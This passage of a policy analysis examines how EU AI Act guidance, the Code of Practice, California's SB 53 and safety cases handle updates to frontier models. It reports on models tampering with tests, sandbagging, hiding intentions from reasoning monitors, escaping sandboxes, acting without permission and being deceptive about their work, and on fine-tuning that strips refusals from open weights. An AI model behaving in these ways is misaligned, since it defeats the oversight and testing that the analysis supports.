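After the same training, a customer that knew the original model's training compute would be at 15% of its limit and would not become a provider, while a customer that could not estimate it would be at three times its limit and presumably would. For any original model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule. Caution makes sense when information is missing, but here the burden falls on the customer, even if the developer keeps the figure secret.

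A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

The guidelines also affect what counts towards the 5%. Providers of models with systemic risk should include the computation used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many long attempts, and on a natural reading all of them count, even though the developer may learn little from most of them. A company that counted only the updates to the weights could report far too low a figure. Testing the finished model does not count. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in estimates, so a modification reported as 30%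 of the original compute might really be 39%, which is over the limit.

It can be unclear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a paid service, the developer usually keeps control of the weights, which the Commission says may be an important factor. Some fine-tuning by customers might therefore count as the developer's own modification. The guidelines also do not specify whether a customer that modifies a model several times must add up the computation. If it does not have to, a company could carry out four rounds of 10% each without reaching the one-third threshold.

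### When the model report needs updating

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of models with systemic risk can assess and reduce those risks. Signing the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, and the Commission may ask them for more information, including about modifications to their models.

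Each signatory to the Code gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's requirements.

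This list suits updates well. In its report on version 1, the developer could have written that its reasoning would fail if the model learnt to tamper with tests or solved a hacking task it had previously failed. The developer would then have to revisit the justification if either happened. The list resembles the limits in an FDA change plan, except that no regulator has to authorise it.

A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

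- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so. (Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use a terminal.) Further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer can all cause this.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
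- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- Something else suggests that the old assessment is materially inaccurate, such as a big improvement in testing methods.

These grounds cover several gaps in the companies' own policies. They include propensities as well as capabilities, so a tendency to tamper with tests counts even if version 2 has gained no dangerous skill. They also include changes in customers' behaviour and incidents involving other developers' models. The legal test is whether the developer's earlier reasoning still holds, so the developer doesn't need to estimate a probability.

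### Whether the assessment must come before release

For most of these grounds, the Code only requires the developer to update the report within a reasonable time. But if a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must complete both the update and a full assessment of the model's systemic risks before putting the changed model on the market.

The strict rule applies only if the change meets the test for an update. If the developer concludes that version 2's training has not materially undermined the justification for version 1, it can release version 2 without a new full assessment. The AI Office can question that conclusion later.

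That conclusion would be hard to defend for version 2. The extra training was meant to improve the model's programming, so its capabilities have clearly changed. The developer could still argue that the change was not material. That would be plausible if the justification for version 1 relied on external safeguards that would also stop a model much better at programming. But if it relied on version 1's failure to complete a long cyberattack, the improvement could invalidate that justification.

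The Code partly avoids the circularity in OpenAI's policy, under which a developer may need to test a model to learn whether it needs testing. Signatories commit to running lighter evaluations at suitable points in the model's life, and they can act on an expected change without waiting for proof that it has happened.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. This exception keeps the workload manageable, but a developer could easily overuse it. For example, it might want to keep version 1's assessment of manipulation because version 2 was trained only on code. It would need test results to support this reasoning, since training on insecure code or car advice changed unrelated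 behaviour in experiments.

A developer can release an updated model before giving the AI Office the updated report, which it must normally provide within five business days of confirming the update. It can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it immediately provides an interim report with its main reasons and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A changed model could therefore be in use for weeks before the AI Office saw the full evidence.

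### The six-monthly update

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among their most capable on the market. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists three exceptions. No update is due if:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
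- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every identified systemic risk

The first exception is narrow because it omits the word "materially". If the developer reported on version 1 four months ago and then released version 2 without an update, it could not use this exception two months later. The six-monthly rule therefore limits how long a mistaken decision about an update can go unexamined.

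The second exception is less well designed. It saves the developer from writing a report on a model it is about to supersede, but customers may go on using the old model for years. Once a more capable model is out, the old one may no longer be among the developer's most capable, and the six-monthly rule would then stop applying to it. The developer would still have to update the report if it had grounds to think the justification was undermined, but it would have no fixed deadline for checking.

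### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both a public summary of the safety framework it uses under the Code and the framework that California requires. The document follows the Code's structure closely, including the duty to record the conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting a risk might fail. But its wording is looser than the Code's in several places.

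| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send the AI Office an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Deliberate changes | Finish the full assessment and report before release | Update the report after an assessment, with no stated link to the release date |

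The difference in the second row matters most for version 2. Suppose the extra training had made the model more inclined to tamper with tests but had barely improved its programming. Under OpenAI's wording, the six-monthly update would be unnecessary, because the exception depends only on capabilities. Under the Code, the change in propensity alone would rule out the exception.

Someone who read only OpenAI's framework would not learn that a full assessment must sometimes be done before release, which is the Code's most important rule about updates. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a summary need not repeat every clause, and that its main rule covers anything that materially undermines the case for accepting a risk. OpenAI also promises to run automated evaluations before deploying models that the framework covers.

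### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. A model trained with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore become a frontier model if an update added 5% more operations.

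SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic information, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

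SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models but don't have to publish a test. The 10²⁶ threshold only determines which models the law covers. It can't be used to decide whether a change is substantial, since version 2 would exceed it simply because version 1 did.

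OpenAI's framework contains no explicit test for substantial modification. It treats the EU model report and California's transparency report as the same document, so OpenAI might argue that its rules for updating the report serve both laws. But those rules apply only to models subject to the AI Act, and a reader in California could not tell from them whether an update like version 2 would lead to a new transparency report.

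A large developer that publishes a clear test is bound by it, because it must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It can change the test, but it must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. That would make it harder to repeat some of the unannounced revisions that Zhu found.

Even then, SB 53 requires less than the Code. The developer must summarise the assessments its own framework called for, but the law sets no minimum for them. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill described the approach as "light-touch" and noted that it did not prescribe particular standards. A developer whose framework required only a brief test of updates could meet its reporting duty by publishing a short summary of that test.

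The transparency report is also due only when the developer makes the model available to third parties. If the company used version 2 internally for six months, it would not have to publish one. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

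### The same update in different hands

The legal position of version 2 depends heavily on who did the extra training. The table again assumes that version 1 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that any customer trained its own copy of the weights.

| Who trained version 2 | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1's developer | Still the same model. Under the Code, a full assessment before release if the change materially undermines the old justification | Transparency report by the day of release if the developer considers version 2 substantially modified |
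| A customer that knows version 1's compute | Not a provider, because 5% is below one third | Probably no duty, because the customer itself used only 10²⁵ operations |
| A customer that cannot estimate version 1's compute | Presumably a provider with the full systemic-risk duties | Probably no duty, for the same reason |

The California entries for customers rely on the definition of a frontier developer, which seems to require that the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 does not specify how the definition applies when one company trains a model and another modifies it.

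### Compute as a legal measure

Compute has practical advantages that no capability test yet offers. A company allocates computing power before training starts, so it can predict whether it will reach a limit, but it can test capabilities only once it has a model. The European Commission also values compute because it combines the number of weights and the number of training examples in one figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. This helps small companies, which need to know whether they have legal duties before they hire a lawyer or testers.

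Setting the limit for modifications as a proportion of the original compute also makes sense, because training on the same examples takes roughly ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many weights. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter for a large model than for a small one given the same modification.

The weakness is in the Commission's justification for the proportion. The Commission plausibly expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to change the model significantly, to a degree that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. But the criterion also exempts smaller modifications, which assumes that they are unlikely to matter. Qi and colleagues' ten-example experiments and the low-compute capability gains that Davidson and colleagues surveyed are strong evidence against that assumption.

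The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications may currently reach the one-third compute threshold. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, since the vast majority of companies can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. This is a fair point, because requiring a systemic risk assessment from every company that fine-tunes a customer service bot would create a lot of paperwork and improve safety very little.

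Someone still has to be responsible for the dangerous exceptions. A company that downloads version 1's weights and removes the model's refusals with ten examples will not normally become a provider, so the responsibility falls to the original developer. Removing refusals is common enough that the developer can reasonably be expected to foresee it and assess it before publishing the weights. However, the developer cannot be expected to foresee how every customer's private data will change the model, and it cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

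The 10²⁵ limit is also becoming less selective as training runs grow. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the Code for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the limit within a few years, and urge the Commission to consider remedies, including measures based on capability.

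Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which companies a law should cover but a poor way to decide which changes need a new assessment. EU law mostly follows this distinction for a model's original developer, because the Code's test for an update does not depend on compute. For other companies, the one-third criterion is used for both decisions. The Commission could improve the criterion without new legislation, since the figure is only indicative and the underlying principle already covers any significant change in systemic risk. For example, it could state that deliberately removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk counts as such a change, however little compute it takes.

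### Enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. The Commission says fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they had not yet fully implemented it. As of early October 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies over their handling of an update for only about two months.

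The guidelines on what counts as the same model are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them and may amend or withdraw them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

One transitional rule may weaken enforcement for older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this rule to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Since later training by the provider doesn't create a new model, a provider could argue that the 2027 deadline also covers a version it retrained and released in 2026. That would be odd, because the retrained version might be far more capable than the model the extra time was meant for.

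In California, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold. The department does not have to propose a definition of "substantially modified".

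## Finding which safety claims a change affects

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a lot depends on whether an update has undermined the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks. A reviewer can work that out only if the developer recorded its reasons and what each one rests on. Safety cases serve this purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a developer must explain why the evidence shows the system to be safe enough, not just collect test results. The idea formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

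### What a safety case consists of

A safety case has one broad claim at the top, for instance that selling access to version 1 does not pose an unacceptable risk. The narrower claims below it are together supposed to imply it, and the evidence for them sits at the bottom, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer works. The developer gives an argument for each link, for example why a particular test is good enough to support a claim. Assumptions are whatever the developer takes for granted in the case.

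A developer might claim that version 1 cannot break into a well-defended company without human help. The evidence might be that it failed at 40 simulated break-ins. The argument would be that the simulated networks were easier to enter than real ones, so a model that failed to enter them would also fail against real ones. One assumption would be that attackers have no better tools than the testers had. Retraining the model puts the evidence in doubt. If somebody publishes better hacking software, the assumption fails even if the model hasn't changed.

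*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that AI systems are safe into four types. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe (inability), that measures around the model would stop it from causing one (control), or that the model could cause one but reliably won't (trustworthiness). In the fourth type, deference, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that it has reason to trust.

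Each of these types of argument is vulnerable to different changes in a model. A new skill can invalidate an inability argument without affecting a trustworthiness argument, and a change in the model's habits can do the reverse. Control arguments can also fail, even though the controls are outside the model, because a more capable model may get past controls that held its predecessor. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely mainly on inability, but developers can no longer make that argument for a model like Astra in cybersecurity.

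They also want every safety case to list which changes it covers and which require an updated one. Their illustrative sketch allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for additional training using up to 10% of the original training compute. Version 2 used 5%, so its developer could keep the old safety case without reviewing it. A list of permitted changes is a good idea, but it should name the kind of training as well as the amount.

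### Following the links

The reviewer starts by listing everything that differs between the old system and the new one. The list should cover the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the length of working sessions, the filters and monitoring, and the people who have access. Writing "no change" where that is true is useful because somebody then has to check whether anything changed.

The reviewer then goes through the evidence and checks what the testers examined. If they observed how the old model behaved, the result is out of date once the weights change, and nobody knows yet whether it still holds. If they examined something else, such as the locks on a data centre, the result stands unless it depended on the model, which reviewers can easily miss.

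The reviewer starts from each doubtful piece of evidence and follows the links up to the claims that rest on it. Most claims need all the claims below them, so a single doubtful claim puts every claim above it in doubt, up to the top one. Occasionally, either of two claims is enough to support the one above. For example, if either a refusal or a filter would stop a request for malware, the filter may be enough while the refusals are in doubt, provided the two don't fail for the same reason.

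Assumptions need a separate check, since an update can make one false without affecting any of the evidence. Tracing from the old evidence also misses any hazard the old safety case never mentioned, because nobody gathered evidence about it. Version 1's review, for example, did not consider that the model might tamper with customers' tests. The reviewer therefore also has to start from the new training and ask what it could have taught the model.

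### Tracing the change to version 2

Suppose the safety case for version 1 rested on five claims, and testers never gave the model a task longer than an hour. Version 2 has new weights and can work for several hours at a time, but its safeguards and users are the same.

| Claim in version 1's safety case | Evidence | Status for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the weights | Attempted break-ins by hired experts | Stands |
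| The model cannot complete an attack on a well-defended network | Hacking tests on version 1 | Needs new tests |
| The model refuses dangerous requests, and a filter catches most of the harmful answers it does give | Refusal tests, and filter tests on version 1's answers | Needs new tests of both |
| The model does not take serious actions without permission | Tasks of up to an hour | Needs longer tasks; the 300 clean trials are a start |
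| Staff can detect and stop an unauthorised action in time | Drills using version 1's sessions | Needs new drills |

The first claim still holds because version 2's weights are stored in the same place, behind the same protections. But the hired experts were people trying to get in from outside. If employees use version 2 on the company's own network, the model itself is a possible intruder, and it is a better programmer than version 1, so the experts' results may not apply to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet or escape security boundaries, to test whether its containment holds against models that capable. Version 2's developer would need a similar test before claiming that its network can contain the model.

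The filter is also unchanged, but its testers used harmful answers written by version 1. Version 2 may write malware in a form that the filter doesn't detect. The developer can easily check this by running the filter on version 2's answers.

The drills are less obviously out of date. Staff and software monitor the model in the same way as before, but what they see depends on the model. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. OpenAI calls this ease of detection monitorability, and measures it during training as well as before deployment. If the extra training had made version 2 less open in its reasoning, the same monitoring would catch less.

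The developer may never have written down the assumption that fails, which is that any serious fault would show up within an hour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Repeating version 1's tests on version 2 would therefore not be enough, because the tests are too short.

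### When one training run can alter every behaviour

Only one of the five claims was unaffected, so the trace hasn't saved the developer much testing. It would probably have saved more in a nuclear plant. An engineer who replaces a pump can use drawings to find the pipes and controls connected to it, and can usually show that the rest of the plant is unaffected. A neural network has no such drawings. All its behaviours depend on the same weights, so one round of training can change any behaviour.

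If a reviewer marks every behavioural test as out of date after any training, tracing which claims a change affects becomes almost pointless. But a reviewer who assumes that training on code affects only the claims about code could miss serious problems, because fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it misaligned on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

A later version can also behave worse than an earlier one. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and tended to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Evidence from GPT-6 Astra about honesty and asking permission would have been wrong for its successor,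 and finding this out took new tests.

The strict reviewer is right that all the evidence about behaviour is in doubt, but the developer can still choose how much effort to put into rechecking each item. Automated refusal tests are cheap enough to repeat in full after every training run. Expert attempts to break the model's safeguards, or studies of how much it helps a novice, are slow and expensive, so their order matters. The trace helps the developer choose that order because it shows how many claims rest on each item. If the hacking tests support the claims about both attacks and containment, they should come before a study that supports only one minor claim. Li and colleagues' finding about distance from the training data is another reason to put some tests first.

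Tracing a change's effects on safety claims more precisely would require knowing which internal mechanisms the training run altered. Buhl and colleagues think that future safety cases may have to rely more on evidence from inside the model, partly because a model could change its behaviour to pass tests. But they note that even developers lack the understanding this requires. Until that changes, links between training and behaviour are educated guesses, and a reviewer should label them as such.

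### Letting software do some of the tracing

Tracing by hand after every update would be tedious, and people skip tedious work when a release date is close. Automated tracing for frontier AI originated in Cârlan and co-authors' 2024 proposal for dynamic safety cases. If the developer stores claims, evidence and the links between them in a form that software can read, a program can flag the affected claims whenever a piece of evidence changes or expires.

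Buhl and colleagues had already described the safety case as a living document. They recommend that developers track measurements that bear on its claims and decide in advance what will trigger an update, such as a new jailbreak. If the safety case for version 1 relied on a refusal rate of at least 98%, and a weekly sample from real use showed 96%, software could immediately mark the claim about refusals, and every claim that depends on it, as doubtful.

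Software can only follow links that someone has recorded, so it would not have flagged the unwritten assumption about one-hour tasks. It could also make matters worse if the team came to treat a screen full of green marks as the assessment. Automation is most useful for the routine work of flagging outdated test results, such as one from March for a model that has since been replaced.

Since 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute has researched safety cases and produced sketches and templates for particular arguments, including one on cyber inability and one on control. Shared templates would make automated tracing easier, because the same claims and links would recur from one model's safety case to the next.

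### What Anthropic and OpenAI write down

Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments in 2024, stressing that they were not full safety cases, which could easily run to hundreds of pages. Its Risk Reports, which come out on a schedule rather than with each model, are similar but more practical. They describe what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and which safeguards are in place, and end with a judgement of the overall risk. The system card for a later model can then explain how that model changes the analysis in the last report. This amounts to tracing which safety claims a change affects, though outsiders can check it only where Anthropic makes clear which conclusions rest on which tests.

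Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records the conditions in which its safety reasoning might fail. This puts its assumptions in writing before anyone has a motive to argue about them, and a reviewer of version 2 could check such a list in an afternoon. But the framework's risk assessment covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used inside the company that might get around oversight, so it mostly excludes models still in training.

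OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly broken out of their restrictions. The paper proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that it is difficult to make a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

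The documentation would cover three layers of protection:

- In alignment training, people and AI agents look for faulty tasks that would reward cheating, and developers track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring of that reasoning.
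- Containment means securing both the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) and the research systems that host it. Developers would attack these themselves to find gaps, and would keep records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring has to catch most misaligned actions of known kinds. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically.

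卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge the document. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security vulnerability, OpenAI plans to pause all related runs immediately. The runs stay paused while people trace which claims have failed, which is a sensible default for a company that can't tell quickly.

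OpenAI also wants developers to trace in the other direction. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's work, and undo the effects. If version 1 had graded some of version 2's coding tasks, a fault found in version 1 would also put version 2's training in doubt.

By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. During training, the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident in the model's alignment. After release, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more. Moving a model to the next stage is a change even though the weights stay the same, because the top claim now rests on different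 evidence.

Zvi doubts that the September guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would be a huge improvement on current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. OpenAI presented them as initial guidelines that it was still putting into effect.

### Have AI researchers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that much of the research on frontier AI safety cases has left out what made safety cases useful in other fields. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification that the developer writes once the model exists, so the model counts as safe because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its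 development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the case.

The critics' conclusion weakens one argument for using safety cases in AI. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues recommend them partly because other industries have used them, but that record is no longer a reason to trust the result if AI developers drop those industries' methods. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision that somebody has already made.

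They also object that a published framework for cyber risk attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. A reviewer might accept this for a first release. When the model changes, though, the reviewer needs the missing argument, because it would explain why the test result supported the claim and therefore what would make the result stop supporting it.

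Some of the literature already partly addresses the criticism. Buhl and colleagues recommended starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but consider it too brief. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method, Assurance 2.0, to judge how much confidence a safety case deserves and which doubts remain. This method would suit an update well because the reviewer could record each test not yet repeated as a remaining doubt instead of leaving it out.

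The comparison with aircraft engines is also limited, because engineers can rely on design decisions when they understand how a thicker blade or a different alloy affects strength. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training plan nearly as accurately, so AI safety cases will have to rely more on testing for now. Work on a safety case should still start early. With a record of what version 1's training rewarded, the reviewer of version 2 would have known where to look for tampering, even without being able to predict the result.

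Feakins and colleagues cite a different objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York team replies that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence of risk throughout development. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other fields, although most practitioners consider them effective.

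OpenAI's move to document safety before and during training addresses the complaint about starting late, but it is more open to another objection. Feakins and colleagues oppose separate safety cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. If version 2's training team knew that some rewarded attempts had involved tampering, but recorded this only in the training run's safety case, the people approving its release could be working from a document that omitted it.

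## Bounding the risk of a change without estimating it

After a reviewer has found which safety claims an update puts in doubt, the developer still has to decide whether the update is safe enough, usually without an estimate of the risk. Sometimes the developer can decide with a bounding argument, arguing that the model's risk is below some limit without working out what the risk is. Similarly, an engineer can let a van cross a bridge that has carried a 40-tonne lorry without knowing what weight would make the bridge collapse.

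Frontier developers use four arguments of this kind.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | A deliberately more dangerous version stays below the threshold, and the released model will be no more dangerous than that version | The released model is below the threshold too |
| Inability with a margin | The model fails tasks that are easier than the harmful one, even when testers try hard to help it | The model cannot do the harmful task, and could improve somewhat without being able to |
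| Precautionary classification | The model may have crossed a threshold, and the safeguards for that level would be enough if it had | The safeguards are enough whether or not it has |
| Exposure limits | Serious harm would require users, tools or a scale of use that the developer does not allow | Harm stays limited, whatever the model can do |

Only exposure limits restrict harm directly. Worst-case tests and inability arguments depend on the same assumption as OpenAI's thresholds, that a model below those thresholds cannot do severe damage.

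### Testing a deliberately more dangerous version

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone could download and retrain it. OpenAI would have learned little from testing whether the model refused dangerous requests, because users could train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

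The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. This matters because a model damaged by retraining would understate the worst case. The team then used reinforcement learning to improve the model in each field, giving it relevant practice material and tools such as a web browser.

They compared the result with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be below High as well. They also compared it with three open-weight models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as a baseline for what attackers could already download.

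In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. It averaged about the same as o3 on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, mostly by small margins. In cybersecurity it never outscored o3, and the extra training hardly helped. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

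This is much better evidence than a refusal test, since few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. The argument fails if some attackers do better than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues concede that their practice material was limited, that their tools were fairly simple, and that further training on general knowledge might have added more than reinforcement learning could. Attackers will also have better tools in two years, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

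The study's attacker scenario leaves out some plausible routes to harm. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Others could build on those weights, but OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

The comparison also depends on how far o3 was below the High threshold. METR points out that o3 was close to it and had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Showing that another model is about as capable as o3 is therefore not very reassuring. Outsiders can't check how close o3 was because OpenAI has not published its criteria for High. The company told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

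METR's review was limited by a non-disclosure agreement and by OpenAI considering only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six urgent recommendations, but METR still wanted clear criteria for High.

Even in this careful study, the team tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the one OpenAI released. They considered the two similar in ability, which is probably right, but the bound already depended on their judgement that the last stage of training made no important difference.

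### Failing easier tasks, with room to spare

Version 1's developer argued that a model unable to enter easy simulated networks would also fail against real ones. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the least demanding ways the model could contribute to serious harm. One might be helping a technically minded amateur find flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice would. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for this ability, such as hacking exercises, and gathers expert opinion or experimental evidence that they are good substitutes. Finally, it tests the model alone and, where the scenario calls for it, with people. If amateurs using the model still perform below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that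 the model doesn't give them that ability and is unlikely to enable harder attacks.

The safety margin is the gap between the tasks the model fails and the harmful task. It has to allow for anything that might close the gap before the next review, including elicitation methods that the testers did not know about or lacked the resources to try, better tools from outside programmers, and further training. On further training, Clymer and colleagues state as a premise that the model must remain incapable even if someone modifies it while it is in use. There is no accepted way to calculate the margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size.

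A developer can at least write down its assumptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that the model just fails tasks that take such a person five hours. The margin is then a factor of eight. If better prompting and tools double the length of task that the same weights can handle every six months, the margin will last

6 × log₂ 8 = 18 months

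If the testers had brought out only half of what the model could already do, the margin would last 12 months. If an update then doubled the model's range again, it would last six:

6 × log₂ (8 / (2 × 2)) = 6 months

Gains in elicitation and gains from training therefore use up the same margin, and a developer that counts only one of them will review the model too late. OpenAI's rule is that any single elicitation gives a lower bound on capability, but an inability argument needs an upper bound, so the margin has to cover the gap between them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) states that testers must either get close to the model's true ceiling or know how to extrapolate to it. Neither is easy, according to the paper, because elicitation techniques improve too quickly for anyone to write a fixed set of rules for doing enough, and stronger elicitation usually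 costs more.

The model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can fine-tune it on good solutions to very similar tasks, which should make sandbagging difficult. This is less reliable for long tasks, where the model's earlier steps lead it into situations the examples did not cover. Testers can also watch for a dangerous skill that stalls while general ability keeps rising. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI proposes assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

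The argument's worst weakness may be that tasks people find easy can be hard for a model. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking to general faults, such as misjudging how long a tool could run, ignoring hints and abandoning promising approaches. A model that fails because it runs out of time may be much closer to success than its score suggests, since better software around it could manage the time.

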